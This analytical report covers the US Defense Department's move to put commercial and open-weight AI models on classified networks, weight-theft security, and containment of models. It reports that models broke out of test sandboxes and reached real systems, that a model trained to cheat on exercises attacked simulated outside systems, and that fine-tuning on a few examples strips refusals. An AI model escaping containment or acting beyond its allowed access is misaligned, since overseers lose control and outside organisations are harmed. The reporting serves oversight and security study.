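The Department also plans to extend GenAI.mil to secret and top secret work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in its AI office, expected more models on the platform "within the next few months", according to Federal News Network's early May report, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. About two months later his superior, Cameron Stanley, said only that the Department was "looking at" higher classification levels. In the article that quotes Stanley, Edwards also writes that GenAI.mil already runs at IL6 and IL7 with seven companies' products. Those companies closely match the ones in the May agreements, so Edwards probably confuses the platform with the agreements.

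### Avoiding dependence on one supplier

Michael said the Department signed so many companies because relying on one had been "irresponsible". He meant Anthropic, but in September he gave a version of the argument that did not depend on that dispute. He said that if the Department had chosen a single developer and it had fallen behind, soldiers would have been stuck with an inferior model. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, called the agreements "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the models make different mistakes.

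The eight companies offer fewer than eight independent alternatives because some sell the same models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and Amazon had agreed to do so for classified work. If OpenAI stopped developing for the military, that would affect three of the eight suppliers. Having several cloud providers protects against other problems, such as a failure at one provider or a dispute over its prices.

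Replacing Claude took a lot of work even though other models were available. Federal News Network reported that Michael had been "pretty confident" of finishing within six months without major disruption, and that military users were slow to give Claude up. Many in government thought it was better than its competitors. The Department did not confirm that it had finished until 5 October, 220 days after President Trump's order.

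Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". A system such as Maven contains instructions that engineers wrote and adjusted to suit one model. It may also need answers in a particular format that other software can read. A new model might write a location differently or call a database tool with the wrong arguments, and engineers have to find such failures before an officer relies on the result. They also have to repeat the tests that showed what the old model did well.

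The Department had to do much of this during a war. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, relays Stanley's statement that forces using Maven struck 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. The Intercept's documents show that OpenAI agreed in February to place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff install and use its replacement system.

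A contract with a second developer therefore reduces dependence only if the Department keeps that developer's model tested and connected. This work costs money continuously but helps only when the first supplier fails. The Department has not disclosed whether it requires Maven or other systems to run on more than one model.

Having several suppliers also weakens each company's limits on use. The Fudan analysis makes this point about the May agreements, arguing that control moves from the developers' policies to the government's contracts and its rules for classified networks. The most permissive model sets the practical limit for everyone who has access to all the models. If one model refuses an officer's request for a list of targets but another on the same network will answer, the refusal delays the officer by a minute.

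The developers could resist this only by keeping similar limits. OpenAI asked the Department to offer other laboratories the same terms, and announced in March that the Department planned a working group of developers, cloud companies and officials. At least one other agreement may have comparable language. A person familiar with it told Finley and O'Brien that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with civil liberties. Finley and O'Brien did not name the company.

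The announcement's common term, "lawful operational use", depends partly on rules the Department writes itself. At a Senate hearing in May, Michael agreed that its policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to the Fudan analysis. The Department could tighten or loosen that policy, and a supplier whose only condition is that use be lawful would have to accept either change.

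### What changes when the weights are public

Michael called open-source AI "a new effort here at the department". Finley and O'Brien reported that he wanted an "American alternative" to the models that Chinese developers publish. Michael and the companies use "open source" loosely, since the strict sense would include the training data and code as well as the weights.

Even before the 2026 agreements, Microsoft had let agencies run open-weight models in its top secret cloud since January 2025. Meta had also tried to decide which armed forces could use its published Llama models. Its usage policy prohibited military and espionage uses, but at the start of November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta called this unauthorized, but it could not withdraw the model because anyone could copy the file.

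A few days later Meta gave American national security agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama. Scale AI, one of the contractors, announced Defense Llama, a version it had trained further for military planning and intelligence work. The Chinese researchers could also download the weights and change them, even though they did not have Meta's permission.

The Department needs a proprietary model's developer to deliver the weights and agree to terms. But an engineer can download an open-weight model from a public website and bring it onto the classified network like any other software, without the developer knowing. The model's licence may forbid some uses, though some open licences have no such limits.

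The holder of the weights can also train a model to stop refusing requests. Engineers pair requests the model refuses with helpful answers, then train it on those pairs until it also answers requests that were not in the set. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small set of examples can remove most refusals. The same method makes a model more willing to summarize secret documents, a change Anthropic made itself in Claude Gov. With an open-weight model, the Department can decide how far to reduce refusals without asking anyone.

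A developer may publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the Department chooses whether to install it and who reads the alerts. The same office that wants a task done could therefore control the classifier meant to stop it. An independent inspector inside the Department with access to the logs could reduce this conflict of interest.

These models also address several of the Department's complaints about Anthropic. No supplier can switch off a copy the Department holds or demand a phone call before an operation, and the Department can keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic might train Claude to refuse necessary work, but an open-weight model that refused such work could be retrained. Outside researchers can also test the same published file, which they can't do with Claude Gov.

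A developer could still poison a model before publishing it, and the hidden behaviour might survive further training. The Department would also have to supply the expertise that it now gets from developers. That need may explain why it sought agreements with NVIDIA and Reflection, even though it could have used their published models without them. The agreements may cover engineering help or versions of the models made for military work, but the Department has not published their terms.

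### Which rules explain the agreements

Choosing several suppliers is an ordinary buying decision. A military department that depended on one database vendor would have the same reason to find another. "Lawful operational use" is also a buyer's term, but it is partly a response to how AI differs from other software. Database vendors seldom write detailed rules about which military tasks their product may perform, and they can't train it to refuse.

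Security rules determine where the models run. A defence official told Nextgov that controlled unclassified information "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers built ChatGPT Mil in an environment separate from the public service. The May agreements use the higher Impact Levels because the data is classified secret or above. Meanwhile, the Department was offering Gemini, and later ChatGPT and Grok, to more than three million people on an unclassified platform.

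The Department's air gap can't contain an open-weight model in general, because anyone can run the same weights on a computer connected to the internet. The air gap can still protect the documents that the Department's own copy reads, and it could stop that copy from sending them out.

The July 2025 contracts required the companies to forecast the risks of their next models so that the Department could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, and that their forecasts so far had contained little evidence. The provision produces briefings but does not restrict where a model runs or what it can access. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might do more, but the government blacked out the whole text.

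The clearest sign of worry about a model's behaviour comes from GenAI.mil. The former defence official told Nextgov that while DISA builds the environment for a new model, the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might escape. This is a reporter's paraphrase of one anonymous person's account, and "escape" could mean that somebody steals the weights. If the word means what it appears to, the NSA was checking whether the environment could contain the model. The Department had already decided on a separate environment because of the data, so the check could affect only how secure that environment was. The NSA may run similar checks on the classified networks, where a model can reach much more sensitive systems, but no official has said publicly that it does.

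## Isolation required because of the model: theft and unauthorized actions

The Department of Defense isolated its networks to protect data, but AI developers have built barriers because of the models themselves. Some are meant to stop thieves from copying the weights, and others to stop a model under test from acting on outside systems. Developers strengthened the latter after several incidents came to light in July and August 2026.

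### Theft of the weights

A developer spends heavily on chips, data and staff to train a frontier model, but a thief who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and can run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. Later work on the subject still uses its terms. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes Security Level 1 (SL1) as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against organized criminals or insiders. A developer needs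 SL5 if a state has made it a priority target.

To defend against the most capable states, the RAND report recommended completely isolated networks for training and research that use the weights. It also recommended special hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

A speed limit on a model's outgoing link hinders theft of the weights because they are far larger than the answers the model sends. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and its link carries 100 kilobytes a second. At about four bytes per token, the link can carry 25,000 tokens a second, enough to send answers to several hundred people at once. A thief who took over the whole link would need 231 days to copy the weights. A service with a hundred times as many users would need a link a hundred times as fast, which would cut the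 thief's time to just over two days. The method therefore protects a small research system better than a popular product. It also makes sense only for protecting very large files. On SIPRNet it would do almost nothing for secrecy, because a one-page memo would cross even the 100-kilobyte link in a fraction of a second.

Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025, as part of the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. In April 2026 it tightened security further because it judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic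 by default, although they are not air-gapped, since approved connections remain.

SL5 still seems to be a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of detailed requirements for data centres, and an essay by some of the RAND report's authors for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a national "sprint" to reach the level. Even if the model file were perfectly isolated, developers' methods and know-how could still be stolen, and an employee can sometimes pass these on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to them.

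The US government briefly regulated model weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's technology chief, called the weaponization of models concerning but said companies were responsible for safeguarding them against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

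The Department may soon have its own reason to guard weights, because some models may be trained on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a report from March 2026 that developers would train military versions of their models in accredited data centres. Such a model might reproduce classified data in its output, so officials would presumably classify its weights. The ordinary secrecy rules would then require the weights to be isolated as well as the documents.

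### Models that reached outside systems

A model acts by writing a command as text. Another program runs the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next one. Developers can therefore put the machine that runs the commands in a sandbox while the weights stay on separate servers. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it practice targets inside the sandbox and turn off the classifiers that would block hacking for ordinary customers.

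In July 2026, OpenAI models left their sandbox during a test of this kind and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that two models took part. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In early August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a breach, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune relayed a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems during a test. By Fortune's count, Google had not disclosed a breach.

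The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found 19 cases in which models went beyond the limits of an evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI said two cases involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. That developer was presumably Anthropic, which said Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in the institute's tests.

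Of the summer's incidents, only OpenAI's in July shows a model defeating a barrier that was working as intended. The others are weaker evidence about barriers. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In Anthropic's three incidents, an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Meta's model also had unintended access.

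They are stronger evidence about how models behave. Anthropic's preliminary explanation was that its models had explained away signs that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A physical air gap would probably have kept such a model off the internet, but would not have stopped the model from treating other computers on the same network as part of its task.

Anthropic also tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. It then gave the model security tasks in which another model made up the result of every command. The trained model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems outside it. The version from before this training and several public Claude models did not behave as badly. Tests may not reveal such effects, since Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release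 had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour but calls the field "unsettled science".

### What the developers did about network access

OpenAI first responded by pausing research-cluster work that let a frontier model run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes new controls between high-risk work and the internet, designed so that one compromised program would not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. The strictest requirements applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability.

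OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. On a classified network, which has a fixed stock of chips, the same system would leave less capacity for users.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It resumed them under a new default in which the test environment has no internet access and its only outside connection is to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Tests that need the internet require a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

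The rules do not apply to customers who use models with their normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. The requirement for isolation therefore depends on the model and the task. Isolation would still be required if every file in the test were public, but there would be little reason for it if an ordinary program replaced the model. No rule for classified networks described so far meets both conditions.

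On September 25, OpenAI told federal agencies and the public that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. Hours later it announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the two events and noted that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) gave a more direct cause, an agent that had got past internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Without tools a model can still write text, but no program carries out its commands, so suspending tool use is a form of isolation that needs no separate network.

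OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, about six days after the announcement, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

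### Classified tests of models

Governments also use classified systems to test whether models can provide dangerous information. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested Claude in a top secret environment to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The environment protected the specialists' questions and their judgments of the answers, because these could reveal which technical details matter in a weapon. It did not restrict outsiders' access to Claude, which Anthropic was already selling to the public.

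The White House's planned voluntary framework for cyber tests keeps its benchmark classified for a similar purpose. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the standards for judging the models are secret too. Developers can't train for a secret test as easily, and publishing its tasks may reveal weaknesses that the government knows about. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret test is any good. A Semafor columnist made this objection, pointing out that governments do not approve drugs or cars by secret methods, but suspected that officials did not yet have much to hide.

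In a hacking test, unlike a test of nuclear knowledge, the model has to act, so the tester must contain the model as well as protect the test material. An existing classified network would be a poor place to contain it, since a model that left its sandbox could end up on the same network as real military systems. A separate test network with nothing valuable on it would be safer. The government has not disclosed which arrangement it uses.

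Some government testing happens outside this framework. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The government's response to the incidents

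Officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) connected the meeting to the recent incidents, but the meeting was about reviewing models before launch, a process President Trump's June order had already started. The White House announced no agreements afterwards. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" and that companies were offering ideas so they could keep receiving federal contracts. A person quoted by Cybersecurity Dive said the administration's emphasis on innovation had not changed.

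A proposal from before the incidents would have affected government networks more directly. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local government. If officials adopted it for classified systems, a model might have to pass its own test before an agency installed it, in addition to the approval its host environment needs. In June, a presidential memorandum pushed the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

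The latest public action on classified networks also favours faster adoption. In a memorandum on 27 October, Michael ordered a study of how the Department can bring commercial AI and cloud services onto these networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. An advisory board will examine whether one security authorization could serve several parts of the Department, and how to remove barriers to adoption. Its recommendations must cover how AI models are managed, which could include limits on what the models may access. Although the memorandum came three months after the Hugging Face attack, the questions MeriTalk described concern facilities, contracts and approvals, not whether a model might act without permission.

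Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, has been more careful with its own agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that it had trained them in a sandbox and then gradually let them work on the Army's part of the Department's network. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reported that people check and retrain the agents between tasks, and that the command intends to loosen the limits in steps. Eubank said that so far none of the agents had strayed. These limits depend on how much the command trusts an agent, and could apply on a classified or an unclassified network.

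### Differences from a classified network

| Barrier | Duration | Testing or use | Designed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified network | As long as it carries classified data | Mainly use | Leaks and intruders |
| Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic | Indefinite | Both | Thieves and, more recently, the model |
| Anthropic's sealed cyber tests | Each test | Testing | The model |
| OpenAI's September pause | About six days | Training, testing and tool use | The model |
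| NNSA's classified tests of Claude | As long as the test material is secret | Testing | Leaks of the test material |
| Army Cyber Command's limits on agents | Looser as trust grows | Training, then use | The agent's mistakes |

The barriers against a model acting on its own are mostly temporary or adjustable, because they interfere with work that developers want to do. Developers remove or relax them after a test ends or when they have more confidence in their safeguards. A secret network must stay disconnected from the internet however well a model performs in tests, and a poor result would not by itself lead anyone to move an unclassified model onto an isolated network.

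A sealed cyber test contains practice targets, so a model that attacks the wrong machine inside it does little damage, whereas a classified network contains intelligence databases and command systems. By default, Anthropic's tests allow no outside connection except to the model. The same restriction would make Claude useless in a system like Maven, where its job was to work with the other software.
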